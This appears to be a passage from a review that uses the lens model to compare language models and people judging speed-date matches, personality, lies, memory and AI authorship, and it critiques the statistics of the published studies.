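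The large number of tests also makes some of the "valid" labels doubtful. If none of the 117 categories were related to matching, about six would still come out significant by chance. After a Holm correction for the number of tests, a validity must reach roughly .11 to remain significant, and word count is the only one of the fifteen published categories that does. ChatGPT's uses of the fifteen are all at least .14 in size, so they remain significant. The evidence about what ChatGPT responded to is therefore much firmer than the evidence about what predicted a match.

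Even .063 is too low, because the dates are not independent. Each date involves two of the 187 students, so the average student took part in about ten. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* deals with this by splitting the romantic interest on each speed date into how interested the person is in everyone, how popular the partner is with everyone, and what is left over for this particular pair. A popular student who isn't choosy will match often and use the same phrases on every date. If that student often says "love", about ten dates will seem to show that "love" predicts a match, all because of one person.

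How much this matters depends on how similar one person's dates are to each other. Suppose two dates that share a student correlate at .3 on a word category and at .2 on matching, which are invented but not extreme values. The cut-off would then rise from .063 to about .09, and positive emotion, negations and common verbs would all be right at the cut-off. The reversal of negations would no longer be secure. Certitude would still show no sign of validity, although its interval would widen to about ±.09.

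### The missing reversed cues

The sorting leaves out any cue that is significantly related to both ChatGPT's predictions and the actual outcomes, but in opposite directions. Valid cues are related to both in the same direction, while invalid and missed cues each lack one of the two relations. Negations, ChatGPT's strongest cue, are missing from all three lists, as are auxiliary verbs, common verbs, analytical thinking and the third person plural. All five appear in the published table of ChatGPT's most used cues, with opposite signs for use and validity.

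Eight of the 117 categories appear in none of the lists, not even the supplement's list of categories that were neither used nor valid. The remaining three may also be reversed cues, but their correlations are not in the published tables. A reader who counts errors from the lists alone will miss reversed cues, the most damaging kind of error, though Matz and colleagues do point out in their text that negations and common verbs work in the opposite direction.

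### Which errors did people share?

The column for human judges most likely describes the people who read the 500 transcripts rather than the viewers, although the column is not labelled either way. Matz and colleagues mark a category when the human judges used it in the same direction as ChatGPT. Positive tone has this mark and certitude does not, although the human judges' correlation with certitude is .08. That correlation would have been significant over 964 dates but not over 500, where the cut-off is about .088. The readers are also the fairer comparison, since they had the same material as ChatGPT.

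Using certitude as a cue is therefore not clearly an error specific to ChatGPT. The readers leaned the same way, at .08 against ChatGPT's .14, and their result might have been statistically significant if they had read all the transcripts.

ChatGPT and the readers made the same error, or at least the same overestimate, with five cues: positive tone, emotional tone, affect, present focus and differentiation (words such as "but" and "if"). These are the only ones of the twenty invalid cues that the paper's table marks as shared, and three of them measure much the same pleasantness. The readers also missed five of the twelve cues that ChatGPT missed, including money. The paper's discussion lists work among the cues that both overlooked, but the table does not mark it as shared.

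Matz and colleagues also write that people, like ChatGPT, took negations and common verbs as bad signs. The readers' correlation with each is −.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero over 500 transcripts. ChatGPT's correlation with negations is almost five times as large, so if the readers made this mistake at all, they made it much more mildly. Auxiliary verbs are a better candidate for a cue that both took in the wrong direction, with correlations of −.12 for the readers and −.18 for ChatGPT, although their validity of .06 is barely significant.

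The paper also argues more broadly that people and ChatGPT rely on the same invalid cues. ChatGPT's ratings agreed more with the human judges' ratings (.29 on average) than with the daters' own reports, and the researchers take this as a sign that both use popular but mistaken ideas of a good date. The cue-by-cue comparison is better evidence of shared errors, because agreement between judges can exceed their accuracy even when they make no mistakes. Two judges like the one with perfect weights in the previous section's worked example would each have an accuracy of .32, yet they would agree with each other at .64 (.80 × .80) if their leftovers are unrelated. Judges who see the same material will usually agree with each other more than with the outcome, because the outcome also depends on things that none of them can see.

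### How well did use fit validity overall?

The cosine between the use and validity columns gives a rough overall comparison across the fifteen published categories. It is calculated by multiplying each cue's use by its validity, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the lengths of both columns, where a column's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The cosine is 1 if the uses are proportional to the validities, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Unlike a correlation between the columns, it stays the same if a cue is scored in the opposite direction.

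The cosine is about .08 for ChatGPT and about .55 for the human judges. ChatGPT's use of these cues was almost unrelated to how well they predicted a match, while the human judges' use corresponded moderately well.

The gap probably makes the human readers look better than they should, because the fifteen categories are the ones ChatGPT used most. A category that misled the readers but not ChatGPT could not be included, so the list contains ChatGPT's largest errors but leaves out the readers'. It also leaves out cues that ChatGPT missed, such as money. A fair comparison would use all 117 categories.

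Much of the cosine comes from word count. Without it, the cosine falls to about .40 for the human judges and −.05 for ChatGPT, whose value had been small but positive.

The cosine also differs from the matching index G because it does not adjust for overlap between categories. When the same "good" counts toward positive tone, emotional tone and affect, it can raise or lower ChatGPT's score three times. The validities are also small and uncertain, so both numbers could change with a new set of dates.

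### What the word categories leave out

The cues described above explain only a small part of ChatGPT's forecasts. Matz and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the forecasts from all 117 categories together, using 499 dates, and tested it on 461 others. Its predictions correlated at .35 with ChatGPT's forecasts, so it explained about 12% of the variance. Agreement between ChatGPT's runs was .80, so random differences between runs can account for at most about a fifth of the rest. ChatGPT was responding to something that these categories do not measure, or to combinations of them that a weighted sum cannot express.

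In the lens model equation, .35 is an estimate of Rs. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the real matches, so nobody can calculate G from it. But if G were as low as the cosine, .08, and the word categories predicted matching at .30, they would contribute less than .01 to ChatGPT's accuracy of .12, and the rest would have come from features outside the list.

Matz and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT interpreted the dynamics of the conversation, such as how the two people responded to each other. That may be right, but the unexplained variance would look the same if ChatGPT had responded to topics, to particular words that have no category of their own, or to how a date ended. For example, an offer of a phone number in the last thirty seconds would barely change the percentage of words in each category.

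### The qualities that ChatGPT named

To learn more about those features, the researchers asked ChatGPT to think step by step and explain each forecast. They then asked a model to sort the recurring reasons in the first 100 explanations into a short, psychologically meaningful scheme. It produced 19 indicators in eight groups. The researchers dropped six that are hard to judge from a transcript, such as body language and the pressure of the event, which left 13.

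ChatGPT then rated every transcript on the 13 qualities from 1 to 9, again three times. Its ratings of twelve qualities correlated significantly with its forecasts. Its ratings of the other, a mismatch in interests or values, did not, and they did not predict matching either.

Ten of the 13 ratings correlated significantly with actual matching. Humour had the strongest correlation, followed by flirtation, talk of meeting again, perceived compatibility, common interests, overlapping social circles, emotional depth, shared values, balanced disclosure and mutual engagement. The ratings did much better than the word categories, and a regression on all of them predicted matches better than ChatGPT's direct forecast did.

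Smooth conversation and moments of tension correlated with ChatGPT's predictions but not with actual matches. Smoothness was also among the reasons ChatGPT gave most often, along with mutual engagement, common interests and perceived compatibility. Of the ten qualities that did correlate with matches, mutual engagement had the weakest correlation and humour the strongest, yet ChatGPT mentioned humour less often than any of those four reasons.

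ChatGPT was prompted to rate each whole conversation for tension, based on whether there were any moments of "tension, disagreement, or awkwardness that negatively affected the interaction". LIWC separately counts conflict words, and that count was related to neither the forecasts nor the matches. ChatGPT must therefore have based its tension ratings on something other than quarrelsome vocabulary.

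ChatGPT's smoothness ratings may have failed to predict matches because smoothness doesn't affect whether people want to meet again, or because ChatGPT couldn't judge it from a transcript. The second explanation is plausible because the question was about awkward pauses, which transcripts record poorly. Matz and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked smooth conversation with attraction. The safest reading is that smoothness and tension, as ChatGPT rated them, were invalid cues on these dates.

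In the prompt printed in the supplement, ChatGPT gives the likelihood of a match before it rates the qualities of the date. A language model produces its answer from left to right, so the ratings cannot have been steps towards the forecast, but the forecast may have influenced the ratings. After giving a date an 8, ChatGPT may rate humour high and tension low partly to be consistent. If so, the correlations between the ratings and the forecast overstate how much ChatGPT used those cues.

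The same spillover can give a rating some validity. ChatGPT's forecast correlated at .12 with matching. A quality that correlated at .60 with the forecast, and had no other connection with the outcome, would correlate at .07 with matching and be counted as valid. If it correlated at .50 with the forecast, it would correlate at only .06 with matching and be counted as invalid. Some of the ten valid qualities may count as valid because of this spillover, and smoothness and tension may have narrowly missed the cutoff. Asking for each rating in a separate conversation, without the forecast, would remove the problem.

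The human judges' forecasts also correlated with many of the 13 ratings, both for judges who watched the dates and for those who read the transcripts. But ChatGPT made these ratings from the transcripts, and nobody asked the human judges how tense or smooth they found a date.

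## Do models misjudge personality, lies and memory in the same way?

Current evidence suggests that models misjudge personality, lies and memory in different ways. When Microsoft's Copilot rates people from their LinkedIn profiles, it uses some valid cues but applies them too widely. Any judge has only weak cues for detecting lies, and models also lean towards "true" or "false" depending on the prompt and the setting. The one study of memory forecasts found no clear relation between the models' ratings and what people remembered, but we can't tell why from its design. Most of the models tested date from 2023 to 2025.

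### Personality from LinkedIn profiles

Psychologists commonly describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Härtel had Copilot, then running on GPT-4, rate the owners of 406 LinkedIn profiles on these traits, narcissism and intelligence, and compared the ratings with the owners' test scores. Copilot rated every profile twice, so the study also measures how consistent its ratings are.

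Copilot's ratings correlated with the test scores at .24 for intelligence and at .20 for both openness and extraversion. With 406 profiles, the confidence interval around .20 runs from about .10 to .29, so these relations are real but small. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped, a correlation of .20 means that Copilot would pick the more extraverted of two people 56% of the time. Human readers may do slightly better. *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* reports that a reader is 1.5 times as likely to pick the more extraverted person as the less extraverted one, or 60% of the time. The two studies used different profiles, so the four-point gap is only weak evidence of a difference.

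Copilot did no better than chance on the traits that are harder to see in a profile, partly because its ratings were noisy. Its two ratings of the same profile agreed at up to .81 for visible traits, but at only .31 for the trait it rated least consistently. At a reliability of .31, a single rating keeps only 56% (the square root of .31) of the correlation between the stable part of the ratings and the truth. A stable correlation of .17 would appear as .095, just short of significance with 406 profiles. Averaging many runs could therefore reveal a little validity where Härtel found none. For a trait rated at a reliability of .81, averaging would make little difference, raising a correlation of .20 only to .22.

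Härtel also scored the profiles on 32 cues and applied the lens model. Copilot used the cues with some consistency and was somewhat sensitive to the valid ones, which accounts for its better-than-chance results. But it also overgeneralised cues, and its ratings separated the traits poorly. These two faults are probably linked. Suppose, as an invented example, that a long list of certificates goes with higher intelligence and with nothing else. If a judge sees the list and raises the person's scores for intelligence, conscientiousness and openness, the cue is valid for the first score but not for the other two. The three ratings will then rise and fall together even where the traits don't. A cue's validity therefore depends on the trait as well as on the set of cases, and a judge can go wrong even if every part of the profile it uses predicts some trait.

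Copilot's ratings were also too favourable and too close together. Neither fault concerns its use of cues, because shifting all the scores or narrowing their range barely changes the correlations. But both faults would still mislead an employer who compares a score with a fixed cut-off, because too many applicants would pass.

The differences between demographic groups look more like cue misuse. According to *In the Blink of an AI*, the software vendor OwnYourAI's summary of Härtel's paper, Copilot gave women higher openness scores than men although their test scores didn't differ. It also wrongly rated older people as more conscientious, extraverted and narcissistic, and as less neurotic. If the summary is accurate, gender is an invalid cue to openness in these profiles, at least in the sense that the two aren't correlated. Copilot may have responded to gender itself, or to occupations and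 phrases more common among women.

Copilot's narcissism ratings from LinkedIn profiles showed no validity, although the profiles do contain cues to narcissism. In an earlier study, *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen*, Härtel, Schuler and Back used valid profile cues and machine learning to predict narcissism and intelligence. PsyPost's *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles* describes the fitted programs as working well. Those programs had an advantage because they were trained on profiles with known scores and Copilot was not. Still, the comparison suggests that Copilot missed usable cues to narcissism, so a lack of information in the profiles does not fully explain its weak results for that trait.

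### Personality from people's own words

Models do better when people talk or write freely. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models streams of thought, in which people say whatever comes to mind, and daily video diaries. The models' Big Five scores agreed with the speakers' own questionnaire answers about as well as acquaintances' ratings usually do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

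This doesn't contradict Härtel's result, because the material is so different. A LinkedIn profile is a short, standardised advertisement, and most people include only what makes them look employable. A diary can include complaints, plans and other people. Even early models had modest success with social media posts. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of .29 (range .22 to .33) between self-reported traits and those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook status updates.

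Averaging also explains some of the difference. Wright and colleagues got their best agreement from the mean score of all the models. If seven models each correlate at .25 with the questionnaire and at .50 with one another (invented figures), their mean correlates at .33 with the questionnaire, because errors specific to one model partly cancel. Marengo and Settanni (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians, and they also recommend combining inferences (*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*). Averaging can't cancel an error that all the models share, such as treating long words as a sign of an open mind.

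Agreement with a questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Marengo and Settanni's ten-item questionnaire has only two questions for each trait, so its scores are noisy, which makes a model look less accurate than it is. Self-image can make a model look more accurate than it is. Someone who likes to think of themselves as outgoing may tick "outgoing" on the questionnaire and tell outgoing stories in the diary, while their friends would call them reserved. A model that took the stories at face value would agree with the questionnaire and be wrong about the person. The predictions of behaviour and mental health suggest that self-image does not explain all of the agreement, but they are weaker evidence to the extent that participants reported those outcomes themselves. A speed-dating match or an intelligence test score is a more objective standard.

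### Why people fail to catch lies

In studies of lies, the outcome is usually clear because the experimenters told people to lie or checked the facts. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pools data from 206 documents and 24,483 human judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

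Psychologists long blamed this on people relying on the wrong cues. Surveys in 58 countries seemed to confirm that explanation, because the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid your gaze, which is not a valid sign of lying. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the explanation with the lens model. They collected correlations between 66 cues and people's verdicts, drawn from 153 groups of speakers, and compared them with an earlier meta-analysis of how liars behave. The table below gives some of their figures. A positive number means that speakers who showed more of the cue were more likely to be judged to be lying, or to be lying.

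| Cue | Use by human judges | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | +.49 | +.19 |
| Plausible account | −.47 | −.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | +.43 | +.14 |
| Seems cooperative | −.41 | −.32 |
| Number of details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Arm movements | +.37 | −.19 |
| Averts gaze | +.28 | +.05 |

Use and validity have the same sign for most cues, and they correlated at .59 across the 57 cues with enough data on both. The cosine between the published columns is about .6, compared with .08 for the word categories that ChatGPT used most on the speed dates.

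The cues correlated more strongly with people's verdicts than with actual lying, with an average size of .25 against .09. As with the letting agent, that gap alone does not show an error, because verdicts are easier to predict than lies. The gap was statistically significant for 22 cues. After Hartwig and Bond divided all the correlations with verdicts by 2.77, the ratio of the two averages, it was significant only for arm movements.

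Hartwig and Bond conclude that people didn't read any cue in the wrong direction. Arm movements are a possible exception, since judges took them as a sign of lying and the liars studied made fewer of them. But the validity estimate comes from 52 speakers, and its interval runs from about −.44 to +.09, so it doesn't establish that judges read the cue backwards. Competence is a stronger candidate for an invalid cue. Judges followed it more closely than any other cue, and its validity was almost zero. However, that estimate comes from only 90 speakers, and a true validity of −.20 would still fit the data.

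### Weak cues or wrong cues?

Hartwig and Bond then estimated the terms of the lens model equation. The cues predicted lying with a multiple correlation (Re) of .36 and predicted the verdicts with one (Rs) of .63. Taking .21 as the usual accuracy of human judges, they obtained:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The last number is the matching index, G. At .93, it would mean that people weigh the cues almost exactly as they should, and that the low Re limits their accuracy. Re averaged .80 in the tasks other than lie detection that Hartwig and Bond cite for comparison.

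The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond found no studies from which they could calculate G directly. They estimated it by dividing .21 by the weighted averages of Re and Rs, which assumes that C, the correlation between the residuals, is zero. When they used values of C from other fields, between .02 and .06, G fell to between .73 and .86. Keeping C at zero but using the medians they report for Re and Rs, .46 and .61, gives .75.

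G depends just as much on the .21. Judges who correctly identify 47% of lies and 61% of truths give verdicts that correlate with the truth at only about .08, so the .21 must come from some other measure, such as ratings averaged over many judges. If the correct value were .15 instead, G would be .66. Future studies could settle this by computing G within each set of statements.

The conclusion that the cues are weak holds despite these doubts. With Re at .36, a judge who weighted the cues perfectly and consistently could tell a random lie from a random truth about 71% of the time when shown both. If people weighted the cues perfectly but stayed as inconsistent as they are, their accuracy would rise from .21 to only .23, or to .28 on the medians. Correcting people's ideas about liars can't achieve much when the cues are this weak, which may be why training courses for lie-catchers have had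 small effects.

People's stated beliefs about how to spot lies are much less accurate than the judgements Hartwig and Bond measured. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people about 17 verbal cues, ten of which earlier research had found to be diagnostic. As a group, the participants recognised two of the ten. They were evenly split on the amount of detail, with 35% thinking liars give less and 37% thinking they give more. Yet in Hartwig and Bond's data, people correctly treat detailed accounts as more truthful.

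Bogaard and colleagues then had the same participants judge eight statements each. Participants with more correct beliefs about cues rated true statements as slightly more credible (r = .14), but their beliefs were unrelated to how they rated lies (r = .01). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", correct beliefs were not significantly related to accuracy on either true statements or lies. Asking judges which cues they believe in is therefore a poor way to find out which cues they use.

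### Do models lean towards "true" or towards "lie"?

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with three early language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People called 59 to 64% of statements true, and the models called 67 to 99% true, depending on the prompt. Deception researchers call this tendency to judge statements true a truth bias. When a model calls 99% of statements true, its verdicts provide almost no evidence about which cues it responds to, valid or invalid.

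A year later, Markowitz and Levine (2025) found the opposite bias in twelve experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. They gave the model recordings of people and varied the length and type of recording, the share of liars and the persona the model adopted. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements true. When people under interrogation denied having cheated, it called more than three quarters of them liars.

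*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports one experiment in which the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, compared with 47% and 61% for people. Yet sensitivity (d'), which measures how well a judge separates lies from truths, is about .21 for the model and .20 for people. Both can barely tell the two apart, but the model tends to call statements lies, while people tend to call them true. These d' values are calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, so they assume bell-shaped scores with equal spread. Even so, they show that 19.5% on truths need not mean that the model mistook signs of honesty for signs of lying.

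The lean also makes accuracy depend heavily on how many speakers lie. A judge with those two rates would be right 26% of the time if one speaker in ten lies, and 79% of the time if nine in ten lie. Markowitz and Levine found an accuracy of 15.9% on one set of interviews when they used a realistic share of liars. A strong lean towards "lie" could produce a figure that low if most of the speakers were honest.

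One result might show more than a lean. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, a preprint, reports that the model performed below chance on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. If half of those speakers were lying, accuracy reliably below 50% would mean that the model called honest people liars more often than it did actual liars. This would suggest that the model reads cues in reverse, but it could also happen if the model's underlying scores varied more for one group than for the other. Having the model rate each speaker on a scale would distinguish these explanations.

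A model's lean toward trust or suspicion can itself come from a cue. Everyone in the cheating interviews was under interrogation, so the interrogation can't explain why the model believed one person and doubted another. But it may well explain why the model was suspicious in these interviews and trusting in other settings. Whether that shift is a mistake depends on how often people lie in each setting. Calling most suspects liars would be right if most of them were lying, but wrong in an experiment where few had cheated.

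### Do reasoning models judge lies better?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, compared such models with ordinary ones from the same companies on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The table shows results for a neutral prompt, which asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The last column gives the sensitivity calculated from the two rates, on the same assumptions as before.

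| Model | Type | Genuine reviews recognised | Fake reviews recognised | Correct overall | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 99% | 10% | 54.5% | 1.04 |
| o3 | reasoning | 75% | 59% | 67% | .90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ordinary | 92% | 33% | 62.5% | .97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 86% | 53% | 69.5% | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | ordinary | 64% | 44% | 54% | .21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | .36 |

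GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 did equally badly by percentage correct. V3 could hardly tell fake reviews from genuine ones. GPT-4.1 almost never called a review fake, but when it did, it was right nine or ten times out of eleven. Its d' is as high as o3's, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single misjudged genuine review. One more such mistake would lower it from 1.04 to .77. GPT-4.1 needed a lower threshold for calling reviews fake at least as much as it needed better cues.

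Barkett and colleagues found that, averaged across their three prompts, reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true and ordinary models 71%. They suggest that working step by step interrupts a tendency to believe. But DeepSeek's reasoning model called more reviews true than its ordinary counterpart under every prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews true under the neutral prompt but only 29% of the same reviews when the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive, so cues in the reviews can't account for the change.

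They also take high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The data don't establish this, because any judge with a strong lean towards "true" will show the same pattern, and the user in these experiments had expressed no opinion about the reviews. To demonstrate sycophancy, the researchers would have to change what the user seems to believe and see whether the model's verdict changes too.

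Weak cues don't fully explain the models' errors on hotel reviews, because the models also missed valid cues. Laubrock's word-frequency classifier reached a d' of 2.44 on reviews of this kind. At its best, with the prompt that mentioned deception, o3 correctly identified 74% of the genuine reviews and 75% of the fakes, a d' of about 1.3. The classifier had labelled examples to learn from and the models had none, at least in the prompt. But its result shows that the words of the reviews contain more information than the models used.

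Supplying models with expert knowledge has so far changed which answer they favor more than how accurate they are. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) built seven search systems, each containing the main publications on one theory of lying. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consulted these systems before judging 700 statements. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them.

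How often the models judged statements true depended heavily on which theory they were given. With texts on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check, they called only 32% of the statements true. With texts on truth-default theory, which holds that most people are honest most of the time, they called 88% true. Perhaps the models treated general claims about how often people lie, or how much checkable detail an honest account contains, as a reason to give the same answer every time.

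Equal accuracy can hide some difference in sensitivity. If half the statements were lies and a model got 54.5% right, its d' would be .25 with a lean of 32% and .47 with a lean of 88%, both low. The theories were also presented as whole bodies of research, which is quite different from an instruction to rely on one good cue.

Models' accuracy at detecting lies also varies with the material. In their review of earlier work, Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which models were nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Court cases may offer stronger cues. They may also offer shortcuts that would not help detect lies elsewhere, such as differences between a guilty defendant's case and an innocent witness's.

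### Forecasting what people will remember

People judging their own memory, unlike people judging whether someone else is lying, may have private access to the answer. Psychologists ask people who have just studied something how likely they are to remember it, and call the answer a judgement of learning. *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared these judgements with ratings by three OpenAI models.

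The study used 45 garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation before they reach the end. One was "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each followed either a sentence that fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or one that didn't ("Bill likes to play golf"). The 78 participants in the final sample each read 22 pairs and rated, from 1 to 10, how related the two sentences were and how memorable the second was. They then saw 44 garden-path sentences without the preceding sentences and said which ones they had read before. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave the same two ratings 100 times for every pair.

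Huff and Ulakci estimated how steeply recognition rose with the memorability rating. A slope of zero means that the rating doesn't predict memory.

| Source of the rating | Slope, fitting context (95% interval) | Slope, unfitting context (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | .167 (.018 to .316) | .104 (.005 to .202) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .013 (−.147 to .172) | .044 (−.087 to .175) |
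| GPT-4 Turbo | .026 (−.143 to .194) | .016 (−.108 to .139) |
| GPT-4o | .045 (−.159 to .248) | .027 (−.090 to .143) |

The table doesn't support Huff and Ulakci's conclusion that forecasting memory item by item is a uniquely human ability. Only the participants' slopes were significantly above zero, but the models' intervals are wide enough to contain the human estimates. Even the largest gap, between the participants and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the fitting context, has an interval from about −.06 to .37 if the two estimates are independent, which includes zero. All six of the models' slopes are lower than the human ones, which is suggestive, but they aren't six separate confirmations because they were all measured against the same people's memory. The intervals are also hard to interpret because the paper's description of the resampling mentions shuffling the ratings within participants and items,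 which researchers normally do to break a relation between variables.

The comparison was also uneven, as Huff and Ulakci acknowledge. Participants were forecasting their own memory, so someone who had been distracted during one sentence, or who had an uncle called Bill, could take that into account. A model could only estimate how memorable a sentence would be to people in general. It would be fairer to compare the average of the model's 100 answers with a person's forecast of how well strangers will remember each sentence. Random variation between the model's answers can't reflect the differences between participants, so treating each answer as a separate forecaster adds noise and flattens the slope.

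Wrong cues, weak cues or noise could all produce slopes near zero, but a general tendency to rate high or low could not. The slopes also don't reflect the clearest valid cue in the experiment, which was whether the context fitted the sentence. Participants recognised sentences better after a fitting context than after an unfitting one, but the slopes were calculated separately for each context. A model that correctly rated every sentence in a fitting context as more memorable would not have improved its slopes by doing so.

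Huff and Ulakci already have data that could narrow this down. The models rated how related the sentences in each pair were, and in the researchers' earlier work with these materials, relatedness went with better memory when the context didn't fit. They could test whether the models' relatedness ratings predict recognition, and whether the models' memorability ratings follow relatedness. If the relatedness ratings predicted recognition but the memorability ratings didn't follow them, relatedness would be a cue the models missed.

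## Which cues mislead models and people about whether a text was written by an AI?

Researchers can test judgements of whether an AI wrote a text more cleanly than judgements of personality or memory. They know who wrote each text because they collected the human texts and generated the others, and the judge sees the whole text. As with the hotel reviews, a classifier trained on word frequencies can also show whether the texts contain valid cues.

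In November 2026, Laubrock published a test of how human chat messages seem to six families of small open-weight models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters and which anyone can download and run. Four of the six families rated AI-written messages as more human than messages by real students.

### Three collections of German texts

Students in a psychology course wrote the human chat messages for the study, so the messages could not have been in any model's training data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. For some of these, the models also received the student's other messages as a guide to style, and then revised their text after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. AI and human messages differed in length, so Laubrock cut each one to its first 25 words. That left 300 messages.

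The second collection has 103 segments of newspaper articles. The human ones came from a local journalist, and GPT-5.4 wrote counterparts with the same key facts. The third has 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half taken from the books and half written by ChatGPT 5.3.

A classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled examples picked out the AI text in about 89% of pairs of chat messages, and in at least 99% of pairs in the other two collections. In a separate experiment, people without such training ordered the chat messages correctly in 82% of pairs.

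### Answers at or below chance

The table gives each model's sensitivity (d') after post-training. A negative value means the model tended to put the texts in the wrong order.

| Judge | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 1.73 | above 3 | above 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −.72 | −.34 | −.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −.81 | +.07 | +.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −.80 | −1.01 | −.02 |
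| OLMo 2 7B | +.28 | −.45 | −.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −.70 | −.07 | −.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −.05 | +.04 | +.39 |

Thirteen of the 18 values for the language models are below zero, though several are too close to zero to be distinguished from it. On the chats, the 95% interval extends about .3 in each direction if the messages are treated as independent. By that standard, Gemma, Qwen3 and Apertus clearly reversed the order, and OLMo 3 performed at chance. The +.39 for OLMo 3 is doubtful because the model assigned only about 30% of its probability to the two answer words.

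Someone using these models would rarely have noticed the reversal, because it was in how strongly a model preferred its usual answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, which included models from before and after post-training, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

Some base models already did worse than chance before any post-training. Qwen3, for example, had a d' of −.68 on the chats. With the same prompt, post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of .34 across the six families.

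### What the models took for AI writing

Laubrock's lens-model analysis of the chats shows that four models went wrong by giving the 34 text properties weights largely opposite to their real relation with authorship. The matching index (G) was −.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −.61 for Qwen3 and −.57 for Apertus after supervised fine-tuning.

Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, but in these messages long words and adjectives were more typical of the students. The AI messages had more verbs and adverbs, a more varied vocabulary and longer sentences, and each of these features correlated with AI authorship at about .16 to .23. Gemma 3 12B's mistake appeared after post-training, when the correlation of its "AI" answers with average word length rose from −.04 to +.24 and with adjectives from −.06 to +.27.

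OLMo 2 is the exception. After supervised fine-tuning its G was +.37, and its answers on the chats were slightly better than chance.

The features that students had named as typical of AI, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation, barely predicted authorship in the shortened messages, and the models barely used them. Revising the AI messages to remove what the students had complained about changed the share of correctly ordered pairs by at most four percentage points for any model.

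### People also distrust long words

People made a similar mistake with much older AI systems. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether self-descriptions of Airbnb hosts, online daters and freelancers were written by a person or an AI. Real users had written half of them, and the rest came from the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the researchers had trained on such profiles. In the three main experiments people were right 50 to 52% of the time, and neither a cash bonus nor feedback after every answer helped.

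The participants agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, so they must have shared some cues. When asked to explain their choices, they often said that family, life experience or the word "I" suggested a human author. Jakesch and colleagues measured about 180 features of the texts and correlated them with both the judgements and the true source, rather than relying on these explanations. A positive number in the table means "more AI".

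| Feature | Use by people | Validity | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long words | +.12 | −.13 | reversed |
| Function words (pronouns, articles, prepositions) | −.13 | +.16 | reversed |
| "I" and "me" | −.21 | +.03 | invalid |
| Focus on the past | −.11 | +.01 | invalid |
| Family words | −.08 | +.01 | invalid |

The main experiments used 7,000 texts, so these validities are precise. For "I" and "me", the interval runs from about .01 to .05, so any relation is too weak to be useful in either direction. People also took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, although texts with errors were more often human, and took contractions as a sign of human writing, although contractions were more common in the AI texts.

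People did use two valid cues, nonsense and repetition. A separate group of readers marked 13.6% of the AI texts and 9.6% of the human texts as nonsensical, and 12.7% of the AI texts and 7.1% of the human texts as repetitive. Judging by those two marks alone would have given 58.8% accuracy, which is better than people did but still low. People's errors therefore came partly from weak cues and partly from wrong ones.

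The cosine similarity between the weights people gave the 15 features in the published regressions and the correct weights (both in log odds) is about .08. It is the same for ChatGPT's word categories on the speed dates, and about .6 for people judging lies. The comparison is rough because the three lists of cues were compiled differently, but people seem to know much less about how machines write than about how liars behave.

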